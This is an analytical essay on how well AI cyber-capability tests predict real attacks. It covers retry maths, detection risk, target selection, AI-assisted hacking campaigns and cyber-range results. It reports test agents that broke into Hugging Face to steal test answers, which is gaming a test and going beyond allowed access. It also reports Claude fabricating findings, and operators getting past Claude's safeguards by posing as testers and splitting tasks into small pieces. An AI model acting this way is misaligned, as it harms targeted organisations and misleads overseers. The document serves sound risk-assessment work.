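Safeguards don't remove a model's underlying ability, and an attacker might get past them by disguising a request, misusing an exemption or stealing the model. Testers who want to measure elicited capability therefore switch the safeguards off, but published comparisons don't always do so. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the scores of three other Claude models with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, so a low cyber score there might reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

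A company can also try to remove the ability itself. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Anthropic said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7. If that works, the model scores lower even with its safeguards off, and the lower score is accurate. But a low score may also mean that the prompts used in testing didn't bring out an ability the model still has.

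### Which attackers get the full ability

Elicited capability is the right measure of what a model makes possible, but many attackers will get less. Someone with an ordinary subscription to Opus 4.8 who asks it to trigger software flaws will get results closer to the 1.0% than to the 78.8%. Anthropic doesn't mention any attempt to get round the safeguards in its account of the test, so a patient attacker could probably do better than 1.0%. It is hard to say how much better, and repeated attempts might draw the company's attention.

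Attackers' lack of skill is a less dependable protection. Wei and colleagues' methods need no hacking expertise, because the model writes its own advice and redesigns its own workflow. Somebody still has to rent the chips, set up practice tasks and notice when the scaffold is misreading commands. But one capable person can do that work and publish the result for thousands of less capable people to use. There is also less work to do if simple scaffolds are enough for the newest models.

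An attacker can avoid a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run privately and retrain. The attacker gets a weaker model, but not by much. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI tested it separately on 70 narrow tasks and reached the same conclusion, which puts the open model about four months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

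Using the weaker model puts an attacker at a greater disadvantage on harder tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in Anthropic's version of Cybench, so a model of similar ability might do almost as well as the strongest models on puzzles like those. On harder work, small differences in general ability can matter a lot. In Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser, with safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, although Anthropic released the two within two months of each other. A criminal who has to use an open model may therefore be nearly as capable as a spy agency of breaking into an unpatched server, but far less capable of breaking into an up-to-date browser.

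A single elicited score therefore can't show what every attacker could do with the model. A safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says developers should match their elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers they are worried about. The paper credits the framework for this but says it should describe those resources in more detail. Without that detail, readers can't tell whether the developer tested for an amateur with $36 or for a government.

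## Retrying an attack and choosing weak targets

An attacker who can't improve an agent any further can still run it again, on the same target or a different one. Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one, which a single-attempt score doesn't show. How much the chance grows depends mostly on what a target does after a failed attempt and how much the targets have in common.

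### Twenty tries at 5%

Suppose an agent captures a particular flag with probability *p* on each attempt, and each attempt starts afresh, independently of the others. The agent fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *k* times in a row with that probability multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If *p* is 5%, 20 attempts all fail 36% of the time, so the agent gets the flag at least once with probability 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 attempts. (A bigger token budget works differently, because one long attempt can build on what the agent has already learned.)

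Testers don't know *p*. They could estimate it from their runs and put the estimate into the formula, but the answer would be too low on average. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so an overestimate of *p* adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away. The standard estimator avoids this by asking how often a random selection of *k* runs, out of those the testers have already made, would include a success. With n runs and c successes, it is

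pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Take an agent that succeeded in 1 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 126 of them leave out the successful one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting 10% into the first formula gives only 41%.

Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times by default and credit the estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. They note that OpenAI calculated pass@12 for its o3 and o4-mini models from 16 runs. With OpenAI's method, a challenge that a model solved once in 16 runs counts as 75% solved.

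The estimate for any one challenge is very uncertain. After one success in ten runs, the true *p* could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which puts pass@5 between about 1% and 95%. Averaging over many challenges gives a much steadier estimate.

### Why the average misleads

The first formula can turn a model's average single-attempt score into an estimate of what an attacker could achieve with retries, but only if every task is equally hard for the model. The table shows three invented models that all score 5% on a single attempt.

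| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% on a quarter of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 5% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% on one task in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, retries add nothing. Applying the formula to the average success rate always gives an upper limit, which can be far above the actual result. For example, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 InterCode-CTF tasks in one attempt and 53 within ten. If it had had the same 47% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved practically all 85, so many of the tasks must have been almost out of its reach.

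Real sets of tasks usually lie between these extremes. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average success rate after k attempts followed the curve exp(−a × k^(−b)), with a and b positive. With illustrative values of 3 for a and 0.3 for b, success rises from 5% on one attempt to 29% after 20 and 47% after 100. Retries still help a lot, but much less than the simple formula predicts.

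An attacker facing one target doesn't know how hard it is, and each failure makes it more likely that the target is impossible to break into. The model in the second row has a 20% chance on a quarter of targets and no chance on the rest, so its first attempt on a target has a 5% chance of working. After ten failures, the chance that the next attempt will work is only 0.7%, because the target is probably one the model can't break into. The chance on an untouched target would still be 5%. Attackers therefore have good reason to move on after a few failures, even if nobody has noticed the attack.

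### Targets that remember

Testers can reset the server and retry a CTF challenge as often as they like. Many real systems are *stateful targets*, which keep a record of earlier attempts. Wei and colleagues give as examples a login page that locks an account after several failures and a website that blocks the address of anyone who sends it a malicious database query. A downloaded program or a stolen file of scrambled passwords keeps no such record, so an attacker can keep trying until the money runs out.

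In their analysis, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt on a stateful target. That is a strict rule, since plenty of failed attempts go unnoticed. A less strict version supposes that each try succeeds with probability *p*, that the defenders catch the attacker with probability *q*, and that otherwise nothing changes and the attacker can try again. Call the overall chance of success P. The attacker either succeeds at once or ends up back at the start with the same chance as before, so

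P = p + (1 − p − q) × P,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + q).

If an attacker has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught on each attempt, they eventually get in 20% of the time. Without the risk of detection, that chance would approach 100% given enough attempts. The first five attempts give a 15% chance of getting in, and all later attempts together add only 5 percentage points.

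The attacker's overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p*. Doubling the chance of success per try raises the overall chance from 20% to 33%, and so does halving the risk of being caught. An ordinary CTF score measures the chance of success but not the risk of being caught, so two models with equal scores could perform very differently against a watchful defender.

An attacker who is caught may lose only an account or an internet address, but the formula treats being caught as the end of the attack. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed a hacker who targeted one Malaysian government body for several days and came back through proxies, which hide where traffic comes from. The two probabilities can also change during the attack. An administrator who has seen one strange login will probably look harder at the next.

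Nobody seems to have measured *q* for AI agents on real networks, but some evidence suggests it could be high. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes distinctive traces in campaigns where autonomous agents used standard hacking tools. Google's threat analysts also found that Russian-speaking hackers' automated tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces, though the tools still succeeded (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

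The company that runs the model may catch the attacker too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it believed belonged to the hacker in the Malaysian case. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't face that risk.

### Practising on a copy

Attackers can reduce the risk further by doing the uncertain part of the work where the victim can't see it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to look for flaws in network appliances. The agents took apart an appliance's built-in software, guessed where it might be vulnerable, wrote attack code and tested it on a copy in the group's lab. If the code failed, they revised it and tried again. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. The failed attempts used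 computing time but didn't alert anyone who owned the real appliance.

Practice can also make an attack harder to detect. A Russian-speaking group in the same report had agents test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer flagged it, before using it on victims.

Suppose, for example, that each attempt to write working attack code succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who makes 59 attempts on a copy of the target has a 95% chance of producing working code. Suppose also that this code gets into the live target in 40% of tries, and that each try carries a 20% risk of being caught. By the formula above, the live stage succeeds 67% of the time, so the overall chance of success is about 63%. An attacker who had to do everything on the live target, with a 5% chance of success and the same risk on each try, would succeed 20% of the time.

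Practicing an attack on a copy helps only if the copy resembles the target. In Unit 42's case, the hacker's agent, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek, downloaded published attack code for n8n, a program for automating office tasks, and found three installations running vulnerable versions. But the attack needed a file-upload form open to anyone, and the only forms the agent found there required a login. A lab copy with an open form would have made the code look reliable, and staff passwords are even harder to copy than form settings.

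The right number of attempts in a CTF score therefore depends on the challenge. If the task is to take apart a program that an attacker could download, pass@30 is a reasonable measure and pass@1 understates the attacker's chance of success. Pass@1 is more realistic for breaking into a live website with attentive staff, where pass@30 could greatly overstate that chance.

### A hundred targets at 2%

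The retry formula also applies to attacks on many targets. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into each of 100 independent targets, the chance that it fails against all of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. It therefore has about an 87% chance of breaking into at least one, and on average it breaks into two.

Uneven difficulty makes retrying the same target less useful, but it doesn't hurt an attacker who spreads attempts over many targets. Suppose an attack always works on two of the 100 targets and never works on the other 98. The average chance of success is still 2%, but now an attacker who tries all 100 is certain to get in.

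The calculation fails if the targets share a defence. If all 100 companies rely on the same firewall service, and the agent has a 2% chance of finding a way through it, the agent gets into all of them or none. The chance of at least one break-in is then only 2%, though the average number of victims is still two. Anthropic's September report includes such a case, in which criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

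Some break-ins are also worthless. If only one victim in ten has anything worth stealing, the rate of useful break-ins is 0.2% per target, and the chance of at least one among 100 targets drops from 87% to 18%. An attacker can make up for this by trying 1,000 targets if each attempt is cheap.

Each victim also takes human effort. Someone may have to sort the stolen files, find a buyer or negotiate a ransom. If that takes four hours per victim, one criminal working 40 hours a week can handle only ten victims a week, however many systems the agents break into. The Chinese-speaking group that practised on lab copies aimed its automated work at organisations around the world but did its hands-on work only on victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and a shortage of people is only one possible reason.

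### Picking out the weak ones

Attackers can look for weak targets instead of choosing at random. Suppose that 1% of websites are weak, and that an agent breaks into 60% of the weak ones and 0.1% of the others. Against 100 randomly chosen sites, the agent would average 0.7 break-ins. If a quick scan first picked out 100 weak sites, it would average 60. Even if only 20 of the 100 sites picked by the scan were weak, the agent would still get into about 12.

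Choosing targets this way restores the first guarantee of a CTF challenge, that a flaw exists. A model's CTF score therefore predicts its chance of breaking into these targets better than its chance of breaking into random ones.

Some criminals go further and look for login details before choosing a victim. One hacker in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that the developers had left inside. These, along with others from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gave the hacker a way into most of the organisations in the confirmed breaches.

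AI agents can choose targets themselves. Before turning to n8n, the agent in Unit 42's case tried a flaw in a program called Langflow. It found only 84 installations online, judged that probably none were exploitable, and decided to look for a flaw in more widely used software. A search then showed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide.

### Thirty chosen organisations

Recorded attacks allow a rough check on these calculations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the attackers got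 into 10% to 17% of their targets.

People chose these targets, apparently for the information they held rather than for weak security. The figure is therefore more relevant to per-target success than most, although it describes a well-resourced group using a model, not a model alone. Even at a 10% success rate per target, an attacker with 30 independent targets has a 96% chance of breaking into at least one.

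The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including scouting networks, writing attack code, trying stolen passwords and sorting through data. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

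Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the operator divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At those ratios, one person could in principle supervise about 20 intrusions at once.

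That is probably optimistic. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which added to the human effort per victim.

### Six hundred firewalls

The espionage group went after particular organisations, but a criminal campaign in early 2026 did almost the opposite. A Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS.

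The attacker scanned the internet for firewalls whose management page anyone could reach and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The attacker got into firewalls that didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker then copied their settings, which contained more passwords, and used those passwords to enter the networks behind them. In several organisations, the attacker obtained every password record in the system that controls staff accounts.

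The attacker did much worse against good defences, recording in notes that services were patched, that ports were closed and that known flaws didn't apply to the versions in use. Amazon writes that the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets" after meeting a well-defended system. In one set of notes, the attacker admitted that a victim's most important systems were well protected and offered no way in. By the earlier arithmetic, moving on is the better choice when there are plenty of untouched targets.

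AI played a different part here than in the espionage campaign. The attacker used at least two companies' models to write scripts and plan attacks, but had trouble whenever conditions differed from the plan. Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium and thinks a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. A model can help in this way without being able to solve hard CTF challenges.

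We can't calculate the attacker's success rate from the 600 compromised devices, because Amazon doesn't say how many the attacker tried. Six hundred successes could be 60% of 1,000 devices or 0.1% of 600,000. The successes weren't all independent either. Some of the devices seem to have belonged to the same large organisation, or to a company that manages firewalls for others, so a single reused password may have opened many of them.

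### Twelve hundred online shops

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found control panels for an AI system called Cairn that hackers had left open on the internet. Cairn gives a group of agents a starting point and a goal, and the agents post what they find on a shared board until one of them reaches the goal. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) links 14 of the panels, which together held more than 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking operation.

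The tasks given to the agents show how the attackers picked their targets. In a typical task, the attackers told the agents that the sites were real online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, and that software had already confirmed that they accepted orders. The attackers had screened the shops for value, but apparently not for weak security.

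Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, or roughly 8%. The human instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, or about $50 per success and $4 per site tried. If those rates held and the targets were independent, spending $200 to attack about 50 similar sites would give a 99% chance of breaking into at least one.

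A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours of probing, and on those sites nobody stopped the agents in time. In one case the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel and got in after hours of trial and error. A test that strictly allowed only one attempt at stateful targets would have missed this break-in.

Not every break-in was valuable. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hackers had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had no sign that the hackers had seen anything sensitive. Reuters couldn't establish how much data they had taken overall. The 8% therefore includes every break-in, valuable or not, and the rate of profitable ones could be much lower.

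Fully automated attacks have also failed. In Unit 42's case, the hacker attempted to exploit more than 460 targets, using both AI and conventional methods. Unit 42 confirmed 14 successes, about 3%, all from the hacker's manual work. The AI agent broke into nothing, but it examined only about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations it had found in China. If one installation in 1,000 had been vulnerable, a sample of 100 would have missed all the vulnerable ones about 90% of the time, while a search of the full list would have found about 25.

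Other cases have higher success rates. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers another campaign that used Cairn. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. The investigators couldn't link each of the 25 operations to a target, so there may have been more than 19 targets, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). Of the first five attacks that Swiss authorities confirmed as the work of AI agents, four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

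| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's n8n case, AI and manual work | 460+ | 14, all manual | about 3% |
| Online shops, Cairn | 1,200+ sites | 100+ companies | about 8% |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | about 30 organisations | "a handful" | perhaps 10–17% |
| Semiconductor, defence and civic targets, Cairn | at least 19 organisations | 10 | up to 53% |
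| Swiss cases | 5 attacks | 4 | 80% |
| FortiGate firewalls | unknown | 600+ devices | unknown |

### Attacks that nobody recorded

The rates in the table probably differ so much partly because investigators learned of the attacks in different ways. NorForge and Unit 42 could read the attackers' records from the online shop and n8n campaigns, which have the lowest rates. Those records included failures. A government mostly hears from victims, and an AI agent that gives up at the login page may leave nothing that anyone reports or that proves an AI was involved. We can therefore learn very little about an attacker's chance of success from the Swiss figure of 80%.

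Even attackers' own records are incomplete. The hacker in the n8n case had deleted a file listing further hosts, so Unit 42 doesn't know how many more hosts the hacker attacked or how many of those attacks worked. The records also come from careless attackers. Amazon found its attacker's plans on an open server, NorForge found open control panels, and the agent in the n8n case accidentally published its operator's entire working folder. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels but assumes that state-sponsored groups know how to secure theirs.

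AI companies can see failed attempts as well as successful ones, but only on their own models and only for users they detect. Anthropic based a study of attackers' methods on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company says the cases in its September report are its most notable and aren't typical.

Missing failures make the success rate look too high, and missing successes make the number of victims look too low. The successes that stay hidden are probably those of the most skilled attackers. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone used AI or credibly may have, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. It doesn't include attacks that nobody wrote up. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177 cases in 2026, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. Some of that rise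 may reflect investigators looking harder for AI.

The records also lag behind model development. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving its stronger Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities, not an attack on anyone's computers.

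## The same models on puzzles, simulated networks and live systems

Records of real attacks seldom show how the model involved would have scored on puzzles, so we can't use them to judge how well puzzle scores reflect real hacking ability. To judge that, we need to compare the same model's results on puzzles, simulated networks and real software. Testers have now published enough results to do this roughly for five models. In the table, The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy are cyber ranges built by AISI, and the scenarios are multi-stage attacks designed by Irregular.

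| Model | Puzzles | Attacks with many steps | Real software and live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% or 49% on Cybench, depending on scaffold | – | 7th, 11th or 15th of 15 on a university network, depending on scaffold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% on AISI's six longest tasks | The Last Ones: 6 of 10 runs; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 | Working Firefox exploit in 70.8% of trials |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% on five of those six | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 runs | 16.1% of 110 flaws in web applications |
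| GPT-5.6 Sol | Averages of 94%, 85% and 51% in three areas | Scenarios: 27% average; Zero Energy: no runs | 34 of 226 challenges |
| GPT-6 Astra | Averages of 100%, 100% and 52% in the same areas | Scenarios: 59% average; Zero Energy: 11 of 11 runs | 86 of 226 challenges |

Success usually falls from left to right across the table, but not always. GPT-6 Astra got through AISI's hardest network in every completed run but solved only 38% of Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware. The cells use different measures, so subtracting one from another can be misleading.

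### Thirty-two steps in a row

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network with weak defences. The agent begins with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

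Both models had near-perfect results on AISI's longest narrow tasks. They did worse on the range, even though they could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt there, compared with 2.5 million on the narrow tasks.

The number of steps can explain much of the drop. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *r* and cannot retry a failed step, it finishes all 32 steps with probability *r*^32.

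| Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 72% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 90% | 3% |

Scores of 98.4% and 96.3% on a set of puzzles are nearly the same. If those were the chances of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and every step had to succeed, the first model would finish about twice as often as the second. Real agents can retry failed steps, and some steps are much harder than others, so these percentages don't estimate either model's reliability. But weaknesses that hardly show on single tasks can cause frequent failure on a long attack.

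AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which may matter more to a company whose valuable files are on a machine the attacker reaches at step 20.

Ten runs per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5. If both had the same chance of finishing each run, their numbers of completed runs would still differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. AISI judged the two to be at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

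The May results came from a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview that did better than the one AISI tested first. Comparing an early puzzle score with a later range score for "Mythos Preview" therefore means comparing two versions of the model.

### Solved once or solved on average

Irregular's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra are easier to compare because one company ran the same model on puzzles, scenarios and real products. The model solved 20 of the 22 narrow puzzles (91%) at least once. Its average success rate was 59% on the ten scenarios, in which an agent has to plan a whole attack and recover from its own mistakes. The model appears to have done 32 points worse on the scenarios than on the puzzles.

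But the first figure counts challenges the model solved at least once, while the second is an average over attempts. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. By that measure, the drop is one percentage point, from 91% to 90%.

The drop is larger when measured by averages. On the narrow challenges, the model averaged 100% in two of the three areas and 52% in evasion (getting past defences). If the three areas count equally, the narrow average is 84%, so the drop to 59% is about 25 points. GPT-6 Astra could therefore do nearly all of the scenarios, but not reliably. For a criminal, the 90% matters more if retries are possible and the 59% if there is only one chance.

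### Real products in four tiers

Irregular's hardest set, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. The agent gets a goal that the testers can check, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out an attack beforehand. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others involve a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular sorted the 226 challenges into tiers by expected difficulty.

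| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tier than on the medium one, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three tiers, so Irregular evidently predicted poorly what would be difficult for these models. Only the elite tier clearly separates what the models could do from what they couldn't.

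A solved challenge can fall short of a complete break-in. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Another success came closer to a real attack. The model found a flaw in a widely used database system that would let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. The latest release was also affected.

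GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 84% on the narrow challenges to 38% on the set without a planted flaw, if both figures are treated as averages. Measured by challenges solved, which seems to be how Irregular scores that set, the drop is larger, from 91% to 38%. But 38% is high for products whose makers are trying to keep intruders out. An attacker doesn't need to get into every product in a company's office if an agent can get into a third of them, given enough attempts.

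Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw weren't enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's next test appears to contradict the conclusion about hardened targets.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI designed the Zero Energy range to test whether a model could break into a well-designed company network in which nobody had deliberately left a route for it (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The range represents a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The corporate, management and research parts have separate account systems. Administrators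 use a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run protective software.

The agent started on a Linux machine connected to the network, without a username or password. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The scrambled password served as a flag, so the agent could still tell when it had succeeded. But it got no hints, and AISI itself didn't know of a way in.

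| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out luck as the main explanation, but they don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would get a perfect score in about one in fifteen sets of twelve runs.

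The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only trying known attacks. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. A puzzle with a planted flaw gives an agent little reason to work this way, so puzzle scores may be a poor measure of the skill that mattered most here.

### What the test made easier

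Several features of the test helped the models:

- AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.
- The protective software ran automatically, but no security staff or defending AI responded to what it detected.
- The systems had security updates only from before September 2026.
- A set of Windows protections for stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents pass off their connections as coming from inside the network.

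The router mistake is probably the most serious, because it let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", meaning that the intruder already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models can take over a network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

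Other features made the test harder than a real attack. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools or look up published flaws. The network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that many organisations have. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations use. Leaving those out removed possible ways in, but it also gave the agents less to navigate.

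The router mistake and the missing Windows protections may explain why AISI's result looks so different from Irregular's. "Hardened" can also mean different things for a network and for a single product. An intruder can use a weakness in any of a network's products or settings, or in how they fit together. A FrontierCyber challenge sets a goal on a particular product, so the agent has fewer alternatives when it gets stuck. A model could therefore fail against every elite product and still take over a network that contains some weaker ones.

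The distinction affects official ratings. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by meeting either the condition about unknown flaws in many critical systems or a second condition. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the second requires the model to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says Zero Energy supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems fair for attacks on a hardened network from an existing foothold, but the range can't show that the models meet the condition about unknown flaws.

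### A floor for what the model can do

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling." A perfect record is only a lower bound, and the testers may not have drawn out the models' full ability. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

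The result is a floor for elicited capability: a model that solved Zero Energy can solve at least networks like it, under the same conditions. It doesn't set a minimum success rate against any given target. The test doesn't rule out that a real company with the same network design, but a correctly configured router and an alert security team, would stop the model most of the time.

### Ten professionals on a university network

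The best comparison on a live network is older; its first version came out in December 2025. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. Each professional and agent had a student account. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules about installing updates, so its networks weren't unusually neglected.

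The team paid the professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours on the task. It built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model creates helpers with instructions for particular jobs. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

The best version of ARTEMIS used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. It submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A version that used only GPT-5 came seventh and cost about $18 an hour, compared with $59 for the best version.

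These ranks depend on a scoring system that adds each finding's technical complexity to its severity and deliberately gives less credit for easy findings, even though an attacker would readily use them. Counting severity alone changes the leader but still leaves the better version of ARTEMIS second. The more important limit is that every professional found at least one critical vulnerability, which gave control of a system. Getting in somewhere on a network this large was evidently the easier part, so a high rank mainly reflects how many serious flaws an agent found and how hard they were to exploit.

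The team then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints, at five levels of detail, about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found the target in 7 of 12 runs with the three most detailed kinds of hint, but in only 1 of 8 with the two vaguest. (The paper's text and table disagree about one vulnerability, but the pattern holds in both.) ARTEMIS could usually exploit a flaw once it knew roughly what to look for. A CTF challenge gives every solver that help, so this is some of the best live evidence that puzzle scores overstate what an agent will find unaided.

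Some differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals had little to do with hacking skill. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a remote-control page that works with a mouse and screen. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers wouldn't open a page with such outdated encryption. ARTEMIS, which works by typed commands, set its tool to ignore the problem.

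### One company that nobody chose for its weakness

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Both companies have published accounts of the break-in. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both modified to refuse less often for the test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took solutions from its production database.

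According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious data set to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They accessed a limited number of internal data sets. The company found no sign that they had altered the models and data sets it offers to the public, but at the time of the disclosure it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

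The agents' success against Hugging Face is unusually direct evidence that AI can break into a chosen target, because they picked it for what it held and not because it looked weak. One success doesn't establish a success rate, though. OpenAI concluded that abilities measured in simulations carry over to real systems, and that models can find new ways into those systems without seeing the source code.

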